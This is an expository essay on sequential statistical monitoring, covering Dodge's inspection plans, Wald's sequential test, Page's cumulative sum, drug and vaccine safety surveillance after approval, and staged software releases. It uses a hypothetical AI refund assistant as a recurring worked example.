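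The guaranteed limit depends on how defects arise. Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability of a defect and independence between items, which means that errors are uncorrelated. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the procedure still guarantees a limit without this assumption, though the limit is different.

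The plan does worst when every item is good during full checking and bad during sampling. With the numbers above, the inspector passes 100 good items, starts sampling, and on average lets nine bad items through before catching one. Nine bad items in every 110 is 8.2%, more than seven times the limit under statistical control.

Short bursts of errors are more dangerous than a lasting fault. If an update makes the refund assistant wrong in every case, about nine errors get through before reviewers start checking everything and catch the rest. But if a fault affects only the claims from one evening delivery, the burst may be over by the time reviewers catch one error, and they go back to sampling after the next 100 good decisions.

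Full checking also requires enough available reviewers. At the shop's normal error rate of 1%, reviewers must check 2,330 of 10,000 claims a day, which takes about 116 hours of work. At 5%, it takes 475 hours. A factory can slow the line until its inspectors catch up, and a shop can make customers wait, but the plan contains the harm only if the shop holds decisions until reviewers have checked them. The plan also assumes that inspectors recognise every defect. Reviewers who share the assistant's mistake will approve 100 wrong refusals in a row and go back to sampling.

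### Weighing each observation

Dodge's inspectors react to a single defect, which makes sense when defects are rare. In a shop where 100 decisions go wrong on a normal day, one more error is very weak evidence of a change, so the shop needs a way to add up evidence from many errors.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed a sequential test, a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide, with error risks the investigator chooses beforehand. An ordinary test loses its stated error rate if someone checks the result after every observation and stops at the first striking one, but Wald's test accounts for repeated checking.

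Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new version of its assistant makes errors in 1% or 5% of its decisions. After each decision, a reviewer calculates how many times as likely the result is at a 5% error rate as at 1%, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total. An error is five times as likely at 5%, so it adds ln 5, or about 1.61. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 5%, so it adds ln(0.95/0.99), or about −0.041.

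The test ends with the version rejected if the total reaches an upper boundary of log[(1 − β)/α], or accepted if it reaches a lower boundary of log[β/(1 − α)]. Here α is the tolerated chance of rejecting a good version, and β is the tolerated chance of accepting a bad one. With both risks at 1%, the boundaries are 4.6 and −4.6. Three errors in the first eight decisions would then be enough to reject the version, while accepting it would take 112 correct decisions in a row from the start.

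The test needs about 110 decisions on average if the error rate is 5% and about 180 if it is 1%, by Wald's approximation, which ignores how far the total overshoots a boundary. A fixed-sample test with the same error risks needs about 340 in either case. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average at either error rate.

This test settles which of two error rates holds, provided the rate stays constant. But a fault can begin after months of good service. If the shop removed the lower boundary and let the total run for thirty days at a 1% error rate, the total would fall to about −7,400. If an update then raised the rate to 5%, the total would take about eighteen days to return to zero, because the new evidence against the assistant would first have to offset the old evidence in its favour.

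### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, removed this handicap in 1954 by not letting the total fall below zero. If zₙ is the evidence from observation n, the update rule is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ),

and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Good results from the past can no longer build up a credit. Whenever the total is at zero, the procedure in effect begins a new test for a change that may have just occurred.

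For measurements with a normal distribution, the user subtracts the expected mean from each observation, divides by the standard deviation, and then subtracts half the shift they want to find. To find a shift of one standard deviation, they subtract 0.5. Ordinary results then lower the total, and results from a shifted process raise it.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with fifteen simulated measurements. The mean starts at 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth measurement onward. No single measurement crosses the three-sigma limit of 65. The cumulative sum reaches 1.6, 3.0, 4.3 and 4.98 on the first four measurements after the change, then crosses its threshold of 5 on the fifth, at 5.9.

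The same chapter compares the average number of points before each method signals:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum needs about 10 points and the Shewhart chart needs 44. The cumulative sum also gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart tests each point by itself, so it ignores a pattern such as a series of results that are all a little too high. It is slightly quicker for very large shifts, where one point is usually enough, and according to the chapter, practitioners often run both charts together.

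A user can also make the cumulative sum more sensitive just after a repair, when there is a fair chance the repair failed. Lucas and Crosier suggested in 1982 starting the total at half the threshold instead of at zero. This cuts the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls from 465 points to 430.

*A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposed combining the cumulative sum with Dodge's idea of checking more when there is reason to worry. Inspectors sample at a constant rate until the cumulative sum raises an alarm. They then collect data as fast as they can until the alarm clears or they stop the process. In a shop, a false alarm would then lead to some hours of extra checking rather than a needless shutdown.

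### The fastest possible alarm

Once Page's rule existed, statisticians could ask whether any other rule would detect a change faster. The comparison has to hold the rate of false alarms fixed, because lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) states the aim as detecting a change as quickly as possible subject to false-alarm constraints. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, expresses the constraint as a minimum, A, for the average number of observations before an alarm when no change happens.

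The delay also depends on how much each observation reveals. If the error rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the average evidence from one decision after the change is

K = p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)].

This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler information, is the average amount that one decision adds to Wald's running total when p₁ is the true rate.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied the average delay in the worst case, meaning that the change comes at the least convenient moment and after the most misleading run of results. For large A, this delay is at least about

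(log A)/K,

and Page's rule achieves it. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal by this standard, and not just in the limit.

The delay grows with the logarithm of A, so raising A from one million to ten million makes false alarms ten times rarer but lengthens the delay by only a sixth. The delay depends far more on the information K, which varies with the fault.

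### Why a subtle fault can do more harm before the alarm

Suppose the refund shop tolerates an error rate of 1%, checks every decision and accepts one false alarm per million decisions, which at 10,000 decisions a day is one every hundred days. The formula gives these delays:

| Error rate rises from 1% to | Decisions before the alarm | Time | Errors above the usual 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
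| 100% | 3 | 26 seconds | 3 |
| 10% | 96 | 14 minutes | 9 |
| 5% | 335 | 48 minutes | 13 |
| 2% | 3,530 | 8.5 hours | 35 |
| 1.5% | 12,600 | 30 hours | 63 |

A rise to 5% causes about 13 excess errors before the alarm, and a rise to 1.5% causes about 63. The smaller fault harms fewer customers an hour, but it takes nearly forty times as long to find. For a small rise δ, K is roughly δ²/[2p₀(1 − p₀)]. Halving the rise therefore quadruples the delay and doubles the number of excess errors, which is the rise multiplied by the delay. Checking only a sample would lengthen all these delays.

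In the earlier calculation, subtle faults did no extra harm before the alarm, because that calculation counted only errors with the same cause. Here, reviewers know that a decision is wrong but not why, so they have to detect a rise above the usual number of errors. If they recorded the reason for each error, 63 refusals that all used the order date would stand out long before the rise in total errors did. Sorting errors by cause may therefore help more with subtle faults than any improvement in the statistics.

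The formula holds for very large A and overstates the delay when A is moderate. For the cumulative sum in the table of shifts, K is 0.5, so the formula gives a delay of log 465/0.5, or about 12 points, but the true delay is 10. For the shop, a more accurate approximation gives a delay of about 220 decisions and 9 excess errors for the rise to 5%, and about 5,400 decisions and 27 excess errors for the rise to 1.5%. The smaller rise still does more harm before the alarm, but three times as much rather than five.

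These delays also assume that the rule is designed for the change that occurs. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* notes that Moustakides assumed observations that are independent and follow one distribution before the change and another after it. Page's rule needs both distributions to calculate the evidence. If the shop designs its cumulative sum for a rise to 5% and the rate rises only to 1.5%, the total still drifts downward on average, and only a chance cluster of errors will trigger the alarm. Detection then takes roughly 40,000 decisions and allows 200 excess errors, compared with 5,400 decisions and 27 excess errors for a rule designed for the smaller rise. A shop that does not know how large its next fault will be can run several cumulative sums side by side, but it must then accept more false alarms or set a higher threshold for each sum.

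A subtle fault can still do less harm overall than a large one, because errors continue after the alarm until the shop withdraws the update. If that takes a day, the rise to 5% causes another 400 excess errors and the rise to 1.5% another 50, bringing the totals to 413 and 113 by the formula. The subtle fault does more total harm only if the shop can stop either one within about three hours of the alarm, or within just over an hour by the finer approximation.

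## Watching drugs and vaccines after approval, 1961 to today

A drug regulator can't detect harm as quickly as a factory inspector can measure a part, because patients must first fall ill and someone must connect the illness with the drug. Meanwhile, doctors go on prescribing it. Since 1961, health agencies have tried to shorten this wait, first by collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects and later by running sequential tests on medical records.

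### What trials miss

Drug trials before approval are usually too small to reveal a rare harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of having no such injury. Among a million users, the drug would injure about a hundred. Trials may exclude the people most at risk, such as frail patients (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017, *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*). Trials can also end too early. Regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib based on trials that lasted three to six months and enrolled low-risk patients, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*.

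Doctors were already prescribing thalidomide, an approved drug, for morning sickness when an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to the *Lancet* in 1961 that about 20% of babies whose mothers had taken it had malformations, compared with the usual 1.5%. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts that Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany at about the same time. For a rise this large, the formula for the fastest possible alarm gives a delay of only about twenty exposed births if one false alarm per thousand births is allowed, so a single doctor could notice the rise without any statistics.

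Governments responded by organising spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies send in suspected reactions on their own initiative. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1965. The World Health Organization started an international programme with ten countries in 1968, and it had 165 members by 2019, according to *WHODrug*.

### Signals without a count of users

A reporting database contains people who took a drug and fell ill, but not the people who took it and stayed well. Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds these:

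| | Heart attack | Any other reaction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Heart attacks make up 10% of the reports for the new drug and 2% of the reports for all the others. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, here 5. With a, b, c and d for the four inner cells, read row by row, *Therapeutic class-specific signal detection of bradycardia associated with propranolol hydrochloride* gives it as

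[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)].

Under a common rule, used in *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, a pair counts as a signal if it has at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and in this example it is about 65.

The ratio does not measure risk, because the table would look the same whether the twenty heart attacks happened among 10,000 users or 10 million. For this reason, *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer*, which uses the reporting database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats its results as signals to investigate rather than as estimates of absolute or relative risk. The ratio also would not change if a drug doubled every kind of harm equally, because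 a and b would both double.

Most reactions also never reach the database. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* puts reporting in Britain at about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of non-serious ones. At a 10% reporting rate, thirty patients on average suffer a serious reaction before the database holds three reports of it.

The ratio doesn't change if doctors under-report all reactions to the same degree, but they rarely do. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, warn that media coverage of a suspected reaction can prompt extra reports. If news stories tripled the heart attack reports in the table, the ratio would rise from 5 to 12.5 even if the number of heart attacks stayed the same.

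Analysts also have many tables to check. Suling and Pigeot calculate that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions produces 225 million of them. If one table in 10,000 crossed the thresholds by chance, analysts would have to sort through 22,500 false signals. They discard most of these by rule, for example because a link is medically implausible, and may discard a real harm along with them.

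### Rofecoxib

Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient has one while taking a painkiller has little reason to suspect the painkiller. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib on 21 May 1999, and Merck began selling it as Vioxx that year. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that in June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. About 0.5% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. This could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and the second explanation was favoured at first.

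A warning appeared on the label in April 2002. In September 2004 a trial called APPROVe found that patients taking rofecoxib had about 1.9 times the risk of heart attacks and strokes of those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health*, a commentary that blames both Merck and the FDA. Whenever a study of medical records pointed to a risk, Merck replied that only a randomised trial could settle the matter, but it did not start a suitable trial and the FDA did not ask for one.

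Rofecoxib was on the market for 64 months, 51 of them after the FDA had the VIGOR results, so most of the latency was response time. Better use of existing evidence might have shortened it. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* describes a later analysis that pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants, adding each trial at the date it finished. The pooled results would have given strong cause for concern by December 2000. Because the comparison groups took a placebo instead of naproxen, a protective effect of naproxen on the heart could not have explained the difference in risk.

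### Replaying the records

Health insurers record who received a drug and who later went to hospital, so their data include the users who stayed well. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested whether a sequential test on such records could have found known harms. The researchers analysed historical data from nine American health plans in chronological order, as if the data were just arriving. The test produced a signal for four of five drugs with a known harm, between 13 and 39 months after the start. It produced no signal in two comparisons where the researchers expected no harm.

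*Using health plan data to improve post-marketing safety* (Platt, 2007) presented the rofecoxib result from the same research network, whose plans had about 7 million members. The analysis compared new users of rofecoxib with users of naproxen, adjusting for age, sex and health plan. The signal appeared in month 34, after 28 heart attacks among the rofecoxib users, who had 1.79 times the expected risk. Platt estimated that with 100 million people under observation, the signal would have appeared by the second or third month.

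That estimate agrees with simple proportion (34 months × 7/100 is 2.4 months), which assumes that heart attacks accumulate at a steady rate from launch. If few patients take a new drug in its first months, detection takes longer, even with a very large network. The researchers also knew to look for heart attacks. And because they compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an early signal would have met the same objection as VIGOR. If the count began at approval, month 34 was early in 2002, well over a year after VIGOR reached the FDA.

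The choice of comparison can change the time needed to detect a drug's harm by a year. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* analysed British records in two ways. Comparing current users with past users showed an 18% higher risk, which became statistically significant three years after launch. Comparing periods within each patient's history showed an 83% higher risk, which became significant two years after launch.

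### A score for counts

Most systems that repeatedly test such data use the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and colleagues developed. Wald's sequential test requires the user to specify one alternative hypothesis in advance, but MaxSPRT uses whichever increased risk fits the data best.

Let μ be the number of events that would be expected among the people who took the product if it were harmless, and c the number that actually occurred. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, a relative risk of R makes the observed count e^((1 − R)μ) × R^c times as likely as no extra risk does. The best-fitting R is c/μ. Substituting it and taking the logarithm gives the score

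c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise.

With 12 events where 5 were expected, the score is 12 × ln 2.4 − 7, or about 3.506. Whether this is a signal depends on how long the analysts plan to keep looking. Before they begin, they choose a limit, the expected number of events at which they will stop. They then set a critical value so that a harmless product's score has a 5% chance of reaching it before the limit. Kulldorff and Silva calculate a critical value of 3.468 for a limit of 10 expected events and 3.512 for a limit of 12, so the same 12 events are a signal under the shorter plan but not under the longer one.

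Looking at the data repeatedly raises the number of events needed for significance. An analyst who looked only once, when μ was 5, would need 10 events for significance at the 5% level, compared with 12 at that point under the plan with a limit of 10.

Kulldorff and Silva's figures for a long plan, with a limit of 200 expected events, show how the wait depends on the size of the risk:

| True relative risk | Expected events by the time of the signal, on average | Extra events caused by then |
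| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 33.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

As with the refund shop's error rate, a smaller rise causes more harm before it sets off the alarm. The last column counts only events among people in the monitoring system. If the system covers 1.7% of all doses, 9.6 extra events in its records correspond to more than 500 nationwide.

MaxSPRT can signal after a single event if that event comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events prevents this and can also make detection more likely and faster. For a doubled risk and a limit of 20 expected events, the requirement raises the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average wait from 6.96 expected events to 6.62. This happens because giving up very early signals allows a lower critical value later.

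### Two vaccines that regulators stopped quickly

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Nine days later, the CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine. In October, the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine and the manufacturer took it off the market.

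The Janssen COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorisation on 27 February 2021. CDC and the FDA recommended pausing its use on 13 April after six reports of a rare clot in the veins of the brain with a low platelet count, according to CDC's *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. They lifted the pause on 23 April.

| | Time from approval to action | People or doses by then | Evidence that prompted the action |
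| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RotaShield | 319 days | 1.5 million doses | 15 reports |
| Janssen vaccine | 45 days | about 7 million people | 6 reports |
| Rofecoxib | 64 months | over 80 million patients | a placebo-controlled trial |

The Janssen response took a seventh as long as the RotaShield response, but nearly five times as many doses had been given, because the Janssen campaign gave about 155,000 doses a day and the RotaShield programme about 4,700.

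Six reports were enough because the illness is so unusual. Six extra heart attacks among 7 million people would have gone unnoticed. If chance would have produced 0.1 cases of the illness, six cases give a MaxSPRT score of nearly 19.

Reports can be enough to raise an alarm and still miss most of the harm. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Because the full course was three doses, 1.5 million doses reached between 500,000 and 1.5 million infants. They probably caused 50 to 300 extra cases, compared with 15 reports.

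Formal monitoring might not have detected the problem with RotaShield any sooner than doctors' reports did. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) applied MaxSPRT to past RotaShield data from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health plans that CDC sponsors. The method would have produced a signal in May 1999, about when doctors' reports were starting to attract attention. The Datalink's records were more complete than those reports, but they covered only about 1.7% of American children under six.

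### Weekly data and their gaps

From 2005, each health plan in the Datalink updated its files weekly, and by 2017 the network was using MaxSPRT to monitor all new childhood vaccines and some adult ones. In 2007, the FDA began building Sentinel, a larger system meant to cover more than 100 million people. Leite (2018) found 31 near-real-time systems for vaccines, mostly American. The Poisson form of MaxSPRT was the most common test, at 44%.

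A monitoring database's size matters most when the illness is rare. By September 2006, 15 people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary paralysis, after receiving a new meningococcal vaccine. Suppliers had distributed 5.7 million doses, but the Datalink had recorded only about 98,500 of them, with no cases. The normal rate would have produced about 0.17 cases in that group. Even if the vaccine had increased the risk fivefold, the chance of seeing no cases would have been 44%, so their absence provided almost no reassurance. The Institute of Medicine's *Challenges for the FDA* (2007) reports Platt's view that the Datalink would need several more years to detect anything but a very large risk.

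Fresh data are also unreliable, because a hospital may submit a diagnosis late or withdraw one after further tests. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) examines how these changes affect a sequential test. Analysts can add a late case at the next look without raising the rate of false signals, but withdrawn cases are harder to handle. If the threshold is 12 cases and three diagnoses turn out to be wrong, the system has sounded the alarm on nine real cases, which score only 1.3 when five are expected. Analysts can wait for the records to settle, which lengthens the delay, or raise the threshold to allow for cases that may be withdrawn.

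### The cost of a false signal

Even if the critical value gives each test only a 5% chance of a false signal, many tests will produce many false signals. An agency that follows four outcomes for each of five harmless vaccines runs 20 tests, and if the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false signal.

The 5% also assumes that the expected count is right. Suppose an agency relies on old records that understate the normal rate of an illness by a fifth. A harmless product will then appear to raise the risk by 25%, and its score will reach 4 after about 140 expected events. A larger database only makes this happen sooner. MaxSPRT's allowance for repeated looks does not correct such errors, so *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats them as a separate problem.

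Errors like this occur in practice. When the Datalink's developers tested their methods on whooping cough vaccines, the older type appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the opposite of what trials had found. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which probably arose because the health plans had become better at collecting the data. Lieu and colleagues chose only clearly defined illnesses for their study of a meningococcal vaccine because vague ones, such as dizziness, had produced false signals in pilot work.

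The harm from a false signal depends on the response. For the meningococcal vaccine, officials issued alerts and revised the leaflet for parents, but vaccination continued. Suspending RotaShield in July also did relatively little harm, because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country. Pausing a vaccine during a pandemic does much more harm. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness summarises a model that CDC's advisers used, in which six months of resumed Janssen vaccination would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths and cause 26 cases of the clotting disorder. That is an average of three to eight deaths for each day without the vaccine, if people did not get another one instead. A long suspension would have done more harm than good even though the clotting signal was real.

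### When the harm takes time to appear

Even with perfect records, an agency cannot count an injury that has not yet appeared. Kulldorff and Silva date each event by when the patient received the product. If the test counts illnesses within 42 days of vaccination, as the Datalink's meningococcal study did, the count for today's doses is therefore incomplete for six weeks. Weekly analysis can reveal an illness that appears after three days, but it does not shorten the wait for the full six-week count.

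The delay is longer for drugs taken during pregnancy. *Safety surveillance for PrEP in pregnant and breastfeeding women* notes that the gap between exposure and birth weakens spontaneous reporting, because other events during that time can obscure the cause. A doctor who needed only twenty births to notice thalidomide's harm still had to wait months for the first, while other women were taking the drug.

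Suppose a harm appears 18 months after the first dose, and an agency reviews the data every three months. If every review recognises the harm, the first case is found after an average of 19.5 months. Daily reviews would cut this by 8%, to about 18 months, and no schedule could cut it further. If 1,000 patients start the drug each day and one in 1,000 will suffer the harm, about 550 patients who will be injured have already taken the drug when the first injury appears. Withdrawing the drug that day would prevent none of these injuries if a single dose is enough to cause them. A lender whose model approves bad loans has the same problem, since borrowers may take months to default.

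Rofecoxib may not be an example of this. The initial APPROVe results showed the extra risk only after 18 months of treatment, which would have ruled out a signal by the third month in a database of any size. But MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports that the trial's final data were compatible with an early rise in risk, and in Platt's data the relative risk soon settled between 1.5 and 2. Platt's estimate is therefore possible, though the small number of events leaves the timing uncertain.

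An agency can get below the floor only by finding something that changes before the patient falls ill. Suling and Pigeot describe an algorithm that searches medical records for abnormal laboratory results after patients take a drug, which could reveal organ damage before symptoms appear. If there is no early sign, the agency can still limit how many people take the drug while it waits. If only 10,000 patients could take it during those 18 months, about ten injuries would follow instead of 550, although patients who would have benefited would also have to wait.

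## Releasing software in stages, 2000s to 2026

A software company can also limit how many people use a new version while it waits for signs of harm, and it can often withdraw the version within minutes. Engineers call this a canary release. In the 2000s the chat company IMVU pioneered software that withdraws a release automatically when business measures worsen significantly, according to *Canary Release*. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its 2018 workbook on running reliable services, describes the practice and reports that, in Google's experience, new software and new settings trigger most incidents.

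### How a canary release works

Suppose the refund shop has a new version of its assistant. A canary release would go like this:

1. Engineers send a small share of claims, say 5%, to the new version. This is the exposed share, f.
2. The old version handles the other claims, and some or all of these serve as the control group.
3. Before the start, the engineers choose what to measure, such as wrong refusals and response times, and how large a difference they will accept.
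4. They wait until the new version has handled enough claims for a fair comparison.
5. If the new version is clearly worse, they send all claims back to the old one. If not, they raise the exposed share and repeat the comparison until the new version handles everything.

The control group matters because error rates change for reasons unrelated to the release. If the shop compared Monday's new version with Sunday's old one, it might only be measuring the difference between weekday and weekend customers. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to a widely used release tool, recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary and giving it the same amount of traffic. But if both versions read the same broken database, both get worse and the comparison won't show the problem. Google therefore recommends also checking fixed standards, such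 as a maximum error rate.

Engineers have to measure each version separately. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1%, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

There is little public evidence on how many incidents canary releases prevent. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, but Davidovich works at Waze.

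### What a smaller exposed share changes

Google's example assumes that engineers detect and withdraw a bad version equally fast with or without a canary, so a 5% canary does 5% of the harm of a full release. The assumption is reasonable for a busy website. At 1,000 requests a second, Google's faulty canary fails ten requests every second, and a monitor that takes a reading once a minute has plenty of evidence by the first reading.

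The refund shop gets evidence much more slowly. In the earlier formula, a smaller exposed share reduces the number of errors during the response but not the number before the alarm. When reviewers check 1% of claims, the fault that makes 5% of decisions wrong causes 600 errors before the alarm. A full release reaches that number in 1.2 days, and a 5% canary reaches it in 24 days. During the two-day response, the canary makes 50 errors instead of 1,000. The total falls from 1,600 errors to 650, so the canary prevents 59% of the harm rather than 95%.

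That assumes the shop keeps the canary running until the alarm. If it expands the release after a week without an alarm, reviewers will have caught fewer than one error on average, and the fault will have a 94% chance of reaching every customer. The shop can avoid this by assigning all 100 daily checks to the canary's 500 claims, which brings the average wait for the alarm back to 1.2 days.

### How many clean decisions are enough

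Suppose reviewers check every decision the canary makes and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n correct decisions, reviewers can therefore rule out an error rate above 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

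The shop therefore needs 30,000 error-free decisions to rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000. A 5% canary takes 60 days to make that many, and checking them takes 1,500 hours at three minutes each. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the shop needs 60,000 decisions. A single error raises the requirement from 30,000 to about 47,000.

When errors are correlated, even 30,000 decisions without an error can be almost no evidence that an AI's error rate is within the limit. The assistant described earlier has an error rate that varies from day to day, with an average of 1 in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1. It makes no errors on about 94% of days. If the shop gave it all 10,000 claims a day for three days, it would have an 83% chance of making no errors, even though its average error rate is ten times the limit. In the extreme case, where all of a day's decisions are right or wrong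 together, three days without an error count as only three observations, which rule out only a fault that is active on more than 63% of days.

A canary can also miss a fault that affects a rare group. Suppose the new version wrongly refuses every claim for a gift bought with a foreign card, and these make up one claim in 2,000. A one-day canary with 500 claims has a 78% chance of including none of them. Running the canary for longer helps only if some of the users who receive the new version belong to that group. Employees often try a release first, and they may never use a foreign card. Google notes that a canary run at a quiet hour is unlikely to reveal a defect that appears only under heavy load.

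Harm that appears slowly is harder to catch. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to finish one piece of work, which can be much longer for video encoding than for a web request. The canary must also run long enough for harm to become visible. If customers complain a week after a wrong refusal, a one-day canary will end before any complaints arrive. As with a drug whose injuries take months to appear, the shop can only keep the exposed share small while it waits.

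### Looking more than once

Engineers usually watch a canary continuously, which raises the risk of a false alarm if they use an ordinary statistical test. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if they look once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. If they look at regular intervals and stop at the first significant difference, the chance rises to 14% with five looks, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. Random variation can produce a significant result at any look, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain eventually.

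One remedy is to plan the number of looks and make each one stricter. With ten looks, requiring significance at about the 1% level each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Wald's sequential test goes further and allows a look after every decision. Without the logarithms, its running total is a ratio. In the earlier example, which compared error rates of 5% and 1%, each error multiplies this ratio by 5 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.95/0.99. When the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

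0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1.

The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot borrow. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, stopping there would make money on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the shop withdraws the new version when the ratio reaches 20, a good version has at most a 5% chance of being withdrawn, no matter how often the engineers check the ratio. The guarantee fails if errors are correlated, because the errors from one afternoon can multiply the ratio by 5 several times.

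A false alarm during a canary release does less harm than one that shuts down a working system, because customers keep the old version for longer. A company can therefore use a sensitive test, but Google warns that operators may ignore or disable a canary process that raises too many false alarms.

### Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Three well-documented failures show what happens when a change reaches everything at once, or when a staged release tests the wrong thing.

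| | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cause | obsolete code in an order router | one settings file | one settings file |
| Spread | one of eight servers, later the other seven; 154 stocks | 8.5 million computers | the whole network |
| First harm to detection | no exact time published | no time published | 3 to 11 minutes |
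| First harm to stopping the fault | about 45 minutes | 78 minutes from release | about 3 hours |
| Recovery | had to close billions of dollars in positions | about 99% of sensors online by 29 July | under 6 hours |
| Loss | over $460 million | $5.4 billion, by one estimate | no figure published |

Knight was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how the firm updated its order router for a new trading programme. From 27 July 2012, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but they missed one of the eight. That server still held a routine Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that activated the old routine. The staged installation could not reveal the problem, because the programme's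 orders only began on 1 August.

When 212 customer orders arrived, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them, producing 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. In the almost hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the obsolete routine, but staff generally did not read such messages. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted long and short positions, so at the average pace it accumulated $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop would have acted far faster than any person could.

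Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated the obsolete routine on those servers too. A canary release relies on the old version being safe to return to, and here the old version had the fault. After the orders stopped, Knight still held the positions from its trades, and closing them produced the loss.

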